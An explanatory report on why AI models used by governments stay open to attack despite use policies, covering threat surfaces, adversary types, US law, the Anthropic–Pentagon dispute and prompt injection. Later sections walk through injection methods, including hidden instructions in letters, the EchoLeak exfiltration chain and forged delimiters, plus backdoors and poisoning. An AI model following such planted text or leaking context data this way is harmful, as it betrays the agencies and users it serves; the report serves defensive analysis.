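# Why AI models in sensitive government use remain open to attack under strict use policies

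## How a government AI system is built and who might attack it

Governments use large language models to search files, summarise reports and draft letters, and some of that work is secret. A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text it receives into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. A large model has many billions of them. Anything else the model uses must be in its context, which is all the text it receives when it answers: instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and stored notes.

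Sensitive information can be in the model's weights or in its context. The weights can retain training text closely enough for the model to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Text from an agency's own files passes through the context, where it can affect every later token of the answer, whoever is asking.

Agencies set use policies for these systems, which are rules in a contract or agency order on who may use a model, for what purpose and with which data. These rules bind the staff and suppliers who accept them, but not a foreign intelligence service. Rules about users also do not change how the model processes a hostile email.

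### One request through a ministry assistant

Suppose a transport ministry runs an assistant, built from ordinary parts, that searches the ministry's document store, reads incoming mail and drafts replies. A port manager writes to ask when the ministry will decide on a grant for repairing a quay, and an official asks the assistant to draft a reply.

Much of what shapes that draft happened long before the letter came. A company produced the model's weights by running a learning procedure on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, which is more than any staff could read.

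The next step was fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. Here the data were several thousand of the ministry's old letters, each with the reply that a senior official had approved. This training produced new weights that make the model write in the ministry's style. The new weights may also contain pieces of the letters, so the file that holds them now needs the same protection as the correspondence.

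The supplier either hands over the model's weights and the software that runs them, or keeps both in its own data centre and sells access. The ministry can check that the file arrived unaltered, but it cannot tell from the billions of numbers in it how the model will behave on every input. The same problem arises with each update.

The official's request starts with retrieval, in which software searches the document store using a query built from the port's letter and places the results in the model's context. The search returns three passages: the published grant rules, last year's correspondence with the port, and an internal note that gives the highest sum the ministry would pay. If the software searches with the official's own permissions, it returns only what the official could open directly, but if it uses one broad account for everybody, it can return anything in the store, and the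 note may be one the official isn't allowed to see.

The software then joins the ministry's standing instructions, the official's request, the port's letter and the three passages into one context. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of such applications to this step, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The ministry's instructions and an outsider's letter both become tokens in a single sequence. The model uses this sequence to produce a draft, which should draw on the grant rules and leave out the sum in the internal note.

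If an assistant can only display text, the official has to carry out any action that follows. But many assistants are agents, meaning models connected to tools, so their output causes actions such as sending mail or running a search. The software carries out each action and adds the result to the context for the next step. The ministry's agent files the port's letter in the document store and, once the official approves, sends the reply. Once filed, the letter is a ministry document that later searches can return, even though its text came from outside.

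Finally, a log records the request, the context, the draft and the actions so that auditors can reconstruct what happened. The log also brings together passages from documents that had separate access rules. If the official was not cleared to see the internal note, the ministry now has a spillage, meaning that protected information has reached a system or person not cleared for it. Copies may remain in the draft, the log and the saved chat.

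A system's threat surface is every point where an adversary can influence it or learn something from it. The ministry's threat surface includes the web pages in the training data, the supplier's updates, the mailbox, the store, the box where officials type, the outgoing reply and the log. An older records system had several of these points too, but the model adds a link between them, because text that arrives in the mailbox can affect what goes out in the reply.

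### Classification and impact levels

How much an adversary gains depends on what the documents contain, and governments grade documents by the harm that disclosure would do. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels for the United States. Information is Confidential if officials can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they can expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they can expect exceptionally grave damage.

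In addition to a clearance, access to a file generally requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, according to The IT Law Wiki. Need to know means that the person requires that particular information for an official task. It is judged separately for each person and item, so an assistant that searches a whole department's files undermines it unless the software checks permissions at every search.

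The order also requires people who summarise or extract classified material to carry its markings forward into the new document, a duty it calls derivative classification. A language model can summarise the material in seconds, but nothing in its weights ties a marking to a sentence. Either the surrounding software has to track the markings or the official has to restore them.

Below the classified levels lies controlled unclassified information (CUI). This is information that the US government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. The Pentagon also sorts cloud services by the data they may hold. In DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, an impact level (IL) combines the sensitivity of the information with the harm that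 would follow from its loss or corruption:

| Level | What the service may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some unclassified information of low sensitivity |
| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data |
| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified data of national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret, on infrastructure separate from the provider's other services |

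The guide excludes missions above Secret, so it does not define IL7, although officials use the label. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

DISA approves a service at a given level through a provisional authorization, which it defines as an acknowledgement of risk based on an evaluation. Residual risk remains after the chosen safeguards are in place, and someone has to accept it. An impact level also rates the hosting, meaning where the data sit, who runs the machines, and which networks connect to them. The port manager's letter would enter an IL5 system legitimately, because the system is meant to answer letters.

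### The scale of use

GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, counted 1.3 million users by May 2026. The department's AI office put the number at 1.6 million in late June (CDAO, 2026).

More than half of the Pentagon's workforce has used GenAI.mil, according to either of two conflicting counts from September. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quoted the Pentagon research official James Mazol, who said on 22 September that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used it nearly every day. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure of more than 2 million from the department's top AI official. The total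 number of users cannot be lower than the number in a single week, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

The platform has most of the parts of the invented ministry's assistant. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists file uploads, retrieval from documents that users supply, web search and saved chat histories. In June CDAO began connecting a store of more than 50,000 defence policy documents to the platform, starting with Gemini. Staff have also built agents. An official whom Harper cites put the number at 100,000 earlier in the year, and the War Department put it at "hundreds of thousands" in its May statement.

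On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal, and all three are cleared for Impact Level 5 (IL5), according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the military version of ChatGPT can be used with controlled unclassified information (CUI).

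Classified networks are the next step. On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7. Breaking Defense noted that the announcement gave no dates and that some of the companies were still settling details. In September Mazol still described the move to Secret, Top Secret and special access networks as a plan. But language models were already on classified systems before these agreements. Claude was in use there through Palantir's Maven toolkit, and the Army's CamoGPT handles classified information on the Secret-level network, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

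Other governments have built assistants for more routine work. Britain announced Humphrey, a package of AI tools for civil servants, in January 2025, and Singapore's public officers have had an assistant named Pair since 2023.

### Four adversaries

Describing attackers by what they can access helps in choosing a defence, whereas knowing their motive or nationality helps little. Four types of access cover most of the ministry's threat surface.

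An outsider may only be able to supply text that the assistant reads. The outsider could be the port manager, someone posing as the port manager, or the owner of a web page that the assistant looks up. Because the ministry's mailbox accepts outside text and the ministry writes back, an outsider can get instructions to the assistant and may be able to obtain information through the reply.

A supplier trains, fine-tunes, hosts or updates the model. A single employee or an intruder on the supplier's network can attack the model even if the company itself is not hostile. Vassilev and colleagues observe that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, so a ministry may depend on firms it has no contract with.

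An insider is anyone who can use an account on the system, including a disloyal official, a curious one, or a stranger with an official's password. Insiders can ask repeated questions, see every answer, and usually add documents to the store.

The last adversary has a stolen copy of the weights, or a device that contains them. Nobody logs or limits this person's queries. They can inspect the weights, retrain the copy and try thousands of inputs against it before sending one to the ministry's own system.

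The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on generative models by the attacker's capability. Training data control means that the attacker can insert or change training examples. Query access means that the attacker can put inputs to the model. With resource control the attacker can alter documents or web pages that the model will later process, and with model control the weights themselves. Vassilev and colleagues do not assign these capabilities to kinds of people, but the four positions match them fairly well:

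| Adversary | Capability | Main attack classes |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who sends documents | Resource control; sometimes a little training data control | Indirect prompt injection; data poisoning |
| Supplier | Training data control; model control | Data poisoning; model poisoning; backdoors |
| Insider with an account | Query access; often resource control | Direct prompting; extraction of instructions, context, training data or model details |
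| Holder of a stolen copy or device | Model control over the copy; full knowledge of the weights | Removal of safety training; training data extraction; preparation of attacks on the original |

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows although its operator never authorised it. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, and the user is often the victim. Poisoning means altering training data, stored documents or model files so that the system later misbehaves. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the restrictions on a model's output.

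An outsider with "little training data control" can still tamper with some of the data. Developers collect training text from lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and replace the pages. Someone who can query a model can also distill it, which means training a new model on its answers to copy its abilities.

The thief fits the taxonomy least closely. Model control in the taxonomy means the power to change the weights, and a thief can change only the stolen copy, not the model the ministry runs. The thief does gain knowledge of the model. Some hostile inputs that work on one model also work on others, so an attack developed privately on the copy has a fair chance of working on the original. The taxonomy doesn't include the theft itself because it covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine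 learning. Burglary and bribery are matters for ordinary security.

The taxonomy also has no class for aggregation, in which an insider combines individually harmless items to reach a sensitive conclusion. The insider may never send the model an improper request. Adversaries can also work together. A supplier's employee could plant a backdoor that passes every test the ministry runs, and an outsider could supply the trigger months later in a letter about a quay.

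## What use policies control and where they stop

Use policies work by agreement, so their force depends on who has accepted them and whether anyone would notice a breach. A supplier's employee who plants a backdoor breaks a contract as well as the law, but the outsider who later sends the trigger in a letter has no agreement with the ministry.

An AI assistant used in government is usually subject to four sets of rules: the supplier's terms of use, the government's contract, the agency's rules for its own staff, and the security accreditation that allows the system onto a government network.

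### Four layers of rules

Supplier terms list what a customer may not do with a model. A lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has made public an unusually detailed account of such terms. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has weaker safeguards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The court described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic can't enforce it technically or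 directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. If a military unit broke the terms, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from the customer, a partner firm or a newspaper.

A supplier can build more of its policy into the model, but then the model refuses some legitimate work. According to the court's order, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable there. Training is also an imperfect way to enforce a policy. Neither side disputed that language models can give answers that diverge from their trainers' goals, or that this risk grows when a model acts with little supervision.

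Contract clauses bind the government and the supplier, and through them any subcontractors. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May accepted deployment on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Clauses can also cover the content of a model's answers. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, described an October memo to acquisition leaders that supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

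A buyer learns of a breach of contract when the supplier admits it, an auditor finds it or the service visibly fails. The penalties are mostly commercial, so they can hurt a company that cuts corners but do little to deter an intruder on its network or an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service.

Agency rules tell staff which AI tools they may use and what information they may enter. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 12 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). It found that 11 had guidelines on the appropriate use of generative AI and that all 12 restricted its use in some way. The General Services Administration and the Department of Homeland Security, for example, let staff put only public information into commercial tools. Agencies learn of breaches through network alerts,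 logs and supervisors, and they need staff to follow them up. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The rules also can't prevent every attack, because an official who follows all of them can still give an AI assistant a letter that contains hostile text.

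Security accreditation, which includes the Pentagon's impact levels, binds the system's owner and the company that hosts it. The *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, from the Pentagon's chief information office, explains how owners should fit security controls to AI systems from purchase to disposal. Assessors test and monitor the system for breaches. Of the four layers, this one has the most effect on the system's technical design, because it can require encryption, separate networks and permission checks. But accreditation approves the routes by which text may enter the system, and hostile text can arrive through an approved route.

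Accreditation also does not determine what the government may use the model for. Claude received clearance for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, and Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company's limits on military use were in force throughout, and the Pentagon did not then treat them as a security risk.

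| Layer | Whom it binds | How a breach comes to light | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier terms | The customer and its users | The supplier's monitoring, if it has any; otherwise the customer or the press | Use on networks that the supplier cannot see; anyone who never accepted the terms |
| Contract clauses | The government, the supplier and its subcontractors | Supplier reports, audits, visible failures | Intruders and disloyal employees; hidden behaviour in the weights that neither party knows about |
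| Agency rules for staff | Officials and contractors with accounts | Network alerts, logs, supervisors | Senders of hostile documents; work on personal devices |
| Security accreditation | The system's owner and host | Assessments and monitoring | Hostile text on an approved route; the model's behaviour on untested inputs |

All of these rules depend on a person reading them and complying, from duty or fear of the penalty. The stranger posing as the port manager does neither. An agency can try to have the model enforce a rule by putting it in the model's standing instructions. The ministry, for example, might forbid its assistant to reveal the most it would pay for the quay. The model then computes its reply from both the rule and the letter in its context. It will usually follow the ministry's rule, which is good enough for house style but does not reliably protect a secret from someone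 who can keep sending reworded letters.

Rules can still reduce what an attacker gains. If staff at the General Services Administration obey the public-information rule, an attacker who takes over their commercial chatbot finds nothing secret in it. A contract can require a supplier to report a theft, and an accreditation can require a search tool to check each user's permissions. These rules work without the attacker's cooperation, but other people have to follow them beforehand.

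### What the law asks for

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, contains the main US instructions on AI in national security work. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some that the designers did not intend. It doesn't specify the level, so an agency could satisfy the definition with a model that resists most attacks or one that resists only a few.

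NSPM-11 is more specific about who may alter a system. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which the mission depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractual clause can bind the company but not an adversary, so the "other means" of stopping an adversary have to be technical.

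The approval requirement should stop suppliers from replacing a model without the agency's knowledge. But the officials who approve a change have to rely on test results and the supplier's description, since nobody can find a backdoor by inspecting the weights. If an employee hid one in a routine update, it would go through the approval process with the rest of the update. The memorandum also doesn't define a material change, so a supplier with an urgent security fix may have to wait while lawyers decide whether the fix counts as one.

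Agency heads must move to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. The memorandum left much of the technical detail to later documents. A governance policy for national security systems was due by 3 September, and baseline security practices and standard test methods by 3 October. The White House asked for the test methods "at appropriate classification levels", so outsiders may never see all of them.

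The U.S. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, set a deadline of 180 days from 18 December 2025. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering and supply chain attacks. It must also cover model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it, and model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the file. The policy also has to set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and set training requirements for staff.

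Section 1512 is organized around attacks rather than permitted uses, so it is a better guide to the threat surface than any usage policy. It omits aggregation and doesn't name poisoned training data, though its coverage of tampering and supply chain attacks partly includes the latter.

The policy was due on 16 June 2026, and a report on the department's existing practices and their gaps was due on 31 August. Neither seems to be public as of early December. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still owed. The law requires the Pentagon to submit the report to the two Armed Services Committees but does not mention publishing it, so the committees may already have it. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how far the Pentagon has put working controls in place against the seven named threats.

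Other proposals would make sure that the Pentagon hears about attacks. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have introduced a bill that would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights, report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included a proposed programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon. A prompt report would let the Pentagon change passwords, withdraw a model or watch for attacks that the thief has rehearsed, but it would not let the Pentagon recover the stolen copy.

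### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known argument over AI use policies in government was about permitted uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would add Claude to GenAI.mil only if the company dropped all its restrictions and accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

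Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations creates uncertainty for commanders. The statement was published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

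Talks failed in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under one law was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). One of the three judges dissented.

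On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and a senior official said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models.

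Neither side's terms would stop an attack, because the two sides were negotiating over what the government may ask a model to do. If the letter about the quay contained hidden text telling the assistant to send out the ministry's internal note, Anthropic's two restrictions would not prevent the theft, since they concern weapons and surveillance and the sender never accepted them. The theft would be unlawful under the Pentagon's wording, but it was unlawful already, and the wording would not help the model recognise it.

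The one security question the designation raised was whether the supplier itself might sabotage the model. In the California case, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after it was deployed on a national security system. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its remaining ground for the designation. The appeals court was more deferential, and its majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

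If the government's concession is right, changing suppliers does little more than change which company the Pentagon has to trust. Like the old models, the new ones read instructions and data through one channel and can memorise training text.

### Mistakes, exceptions and unapproved tools

Most people with an account intend to follow the rules, but some will still cause a spillage. An official in a hurry may attach a whole spreadsheet when only one column is needed, or paste a paragraph from a restricted report into a tool approved only for public material.

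On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The uploads reportedly set off security alerts and led to a review by the Department of Homeland Security.

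CISA has confirmed that Gottumukkala used ChatGPT, but the reported uploads still lack official confirmation. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, the agency said that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorised temporary exception, and that it blocks the service by default. The detailed account of the uploads comes from four unnamed officials. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to ask whether the account was accurate and to request the documents and the findings of the review.

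If the report is right, CISA had a technical block and lifted it for its director. After that, only the director's judgement could keep restricted files off an outside company's servers. The alerts helped the department investigate but could not retrieve the files. Grassley also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents.

Written rules are also hard to keep current. A policy written for chatbots may soon have to cover agents that can send email. Officials at six of the 12 agencies told GAO they struggled to keep policies on appropriate use up to date. The General Services Administration said new developments may outpace its policies, and the Energy Department found it hard to write a policy that fully defines the technology and its limits. The 11 agencies with public inventories reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

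Pentagon officials told GAO that AI does not always need its own rules, and some older rules do cover it. A long-standing ban on sending restricted files to outside websites, for example, already applies to public chatbots. But older rules mostly cover what staff put into a system, and Pentagon officials also warned that a model might combine unclassified training data into a classified answer.

Staff also have a reason to prefer tools their agency has not approved, because those tools are often better. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That is one anonymous person's estimate, and the official did not describe putting government files into Claude. Still, a twelvefold difference is a strong temptation, and some managers add to the pressure. Another official at the same conference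 had told staff not to bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once.

Congress evidently expects some staff to break the rules, since section 1512 requires the Pentagon's report to assess the risks from unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. A ban may stop staff from using such a model on an office machine, especially if the network blocks it. The agency neither blocks nor logs the use of these models on home computers, so it depends on employees to leave the files at work.

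The official with the Claude subscription complained in particular that GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox. The official loses hours of work to that restriction, but it also keeps strangers' emails out of the model's context unless somebody pastes them in.

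## Hostile instructions hidden in the documents a model reads

Once an agency connects an assistant to an inbox, anyone who can email that inbox can attempt a prompt injection by including an instruction that they hope the model will follow. The sender does not need an account, a password or any contact with the agency's staff.

### From a letter to an unauthorised action

Suppose someone posing as the port manager writes to the transport ministry about the quay. Most of the letter is an ordinary question about the grant, but one sentence asks for the reply to include the highest sum the ministry would pay. The impostor could leave that sentence visible or set it in tiny white type at the foot of the page. The white type would hide it only from human readers, because the software that extracts the text for the model usually discards colour and size.

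An official asks the assistant to draft a reply, and retrieval again brings in the internal note with the maximum sum. The context now contains both that secret figure and a request for it.

The model computes the probability of each next token from everything in the context. Developers train models to be helpful, which largely means carrying out requests, so the impostor's sentence, which is worded as a request, makes the model more likely to state the sum in its draft. The ministry's instruction to keep internal figures private makes this less likely. Nothing in the calculation guarantees that the ministry's instruction will have the greater effect, and if it doesn't, the sum appears in the draft.

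The outcome depends on the assistant's tools and on the people who review its drafts. An official who reads the draft carefully will delete the figure, but one who approves forty replies a day may miss it. If an agent sends routine replies by itself, nobody can catch the figure before the reply goes out.

Some injected instructions leave nothing unusual for the official to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

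The impostor's letter can also take effect weeks later, if another official's search for port grants returns the filed copy. The model then reads the hostile sentence while working for someone who has never seen the mailbox, and deleting the original email no longer helps.

The ministry can't solve this by telling the model to ignore every request in a letter, because answering letters means dealing with the requests in them. The real port manager may want a reply by Friday and a copy of the grant rules, and a good draft will address both. The model has to work out which requests the ministry would want it to meet, and a hostile request can look much like a legitimate one.

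### Why a complete fix may be impossible

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says prompt injection may never go away completely. He compares it with an older attack on databases.

SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. A careless programmer may build a query by pasting a website visitor's text into a command. If the visitor types a piece of SQL, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything the database holds. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text. The database engine then processes the text only as a value, never as a command, so this works even for inputs that nobody has thought of.

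A language model has no boundary to enforce between its instructions and the documents it reads. It only predicts the next token from the text so far, and a ministry's instructions go through the same calculation as a stranger's letter.

Every defence based on the model's reading of the text therefore adds a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. Developers can mark untrusted text, try to detect hostile passages, or train the model to give some instructions priority. David C accepts that such measures can make attacks harder, but none of them separates instructions from data as a parameterised query does. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model.

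David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a clerk might get a ministry's print service, which can open every file, to print one that the clerk has no right to read. The usual fix is to make the service check the clerk's permissions as well as its own. The ministry's assistant resembles the print service because it can read the internal note and write to outsiders on the ministry's behalf, while the impostor can do neither. But the fix requires knowing whose request the program is carrying out, and a model that works from a mixture of texts can't reliably trace its next sentence to one of them. This is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". The NCSC advises using ordinary software to limit what an assistant can do after it reads a stranger's text.

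Developers can change or label untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Microsoft uses a version of this called spotlighting, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports. However, the labels are tokens too, and attackers can imitate them. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked at least once and tried them on a range of models. Attacks with fake syntax and delimiters, which imitate the marks that separate parts of the context, were among the most successful, at around 30%. Developers can make the marks harder to forge by choosing new random ones for each document, but the model still has to give them more weight than the text they enclose.

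Stronger evidence supports training models to rank instructions by their source. Developers reward the model for putting the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a retrieved document. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models predict next tokens, so the NCSC's premise cannot explain this seventeenfold difference. General ability does not explain much of it either, since success rates correlated only weakly, and not statistically significantly, with scores on a difficult science test. Dziemian and colleagues think the model's family and training recipe matter more. But special training does not guarantee success. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection, and it still belonged to the group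 of open-weight models that were generally easier to attack.

The NCSC's argument is therefore convincing about what can be guaranteed, but it is little help in estimating how often models will fail. A programmer can guarantee that a database will never run a visitor's text as a command, but nobody can guarantee the equivalent for a model. Training can still make failures rare, perhaps rare enough for tasks where one failure does little harm.

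Developers have said much the same. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called the problem "far from" solved when the company released Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, commented in June on a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts had failed. He credited training with making attacks much harder, but advised against any live system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

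### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mailboxes, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but the mailboxes it searches can contain emails from outsiders. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

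The attack began with a long email whose instructions seemed meant for the employee. The text never mentioned AI or Copilot, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through. The researchers had divided the email into sections on everyday office subjects such as leave and staff induction, and repeated the instructions in each. Search software often splits a long document into pieces and compares each piece with the user's question. Because the email covered so many subjects, one piece was likely to match whatever the employee asked next.

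Nothing more happened until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. Retrieval then added part of the email and some internal material to the context. The hostile text contained instructions to find the most sensitive item in the context and write a web address that included it. The model followed them and put the address in its answer.

Copilot's software normally removes outside links from answers, but it failed to recognise a less common way of writing them. The researchers used the same gap to insert an image, because a browser fetches images without waiting for a click. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other servers on request. The browser's request therefore went through Teams to the attacker's server, with the secret included in the address. Another line in the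 email kept Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee had little reason to suspect it.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a major AI application. The employee did not have to click on anything, but the attack did depend on them using Copilot normally. The attack could have disclosed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files and messages Copilot had retrieved. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have prevented it.

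EchoLeak was a working attack that researchers demonstrated on a commercial product. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

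The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that got past the injection filter, the removal of links and the browser's list of approved sites. The last two defences failed because of specific gaps in ordinary software, which a supplier can find and close. The filter's task was harder because it had to recognise hostile intent in an email that read like office advice. Closing the gaps would stop this way of getting data out, but the model could still follow instructions in another email from a stranger.

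Ravia calls an attack an "LLM scope violation" when untrusted text causes a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to open files for it, which is known as the confused deputy problem. A use policy would not have prevented this, since the employee could have asked a permitted question in an approved tool and still lost the data.

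### Success rates in competitions and system cards

EchoLeak is one attack on one product, so a ministry cannot use it to estimate how often such attacks work. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition that gives a better idea. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the British and US government AI institutes, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment. To win, they usually had to make the model take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user, though about a fifth of the scenarios tested only one of the two.

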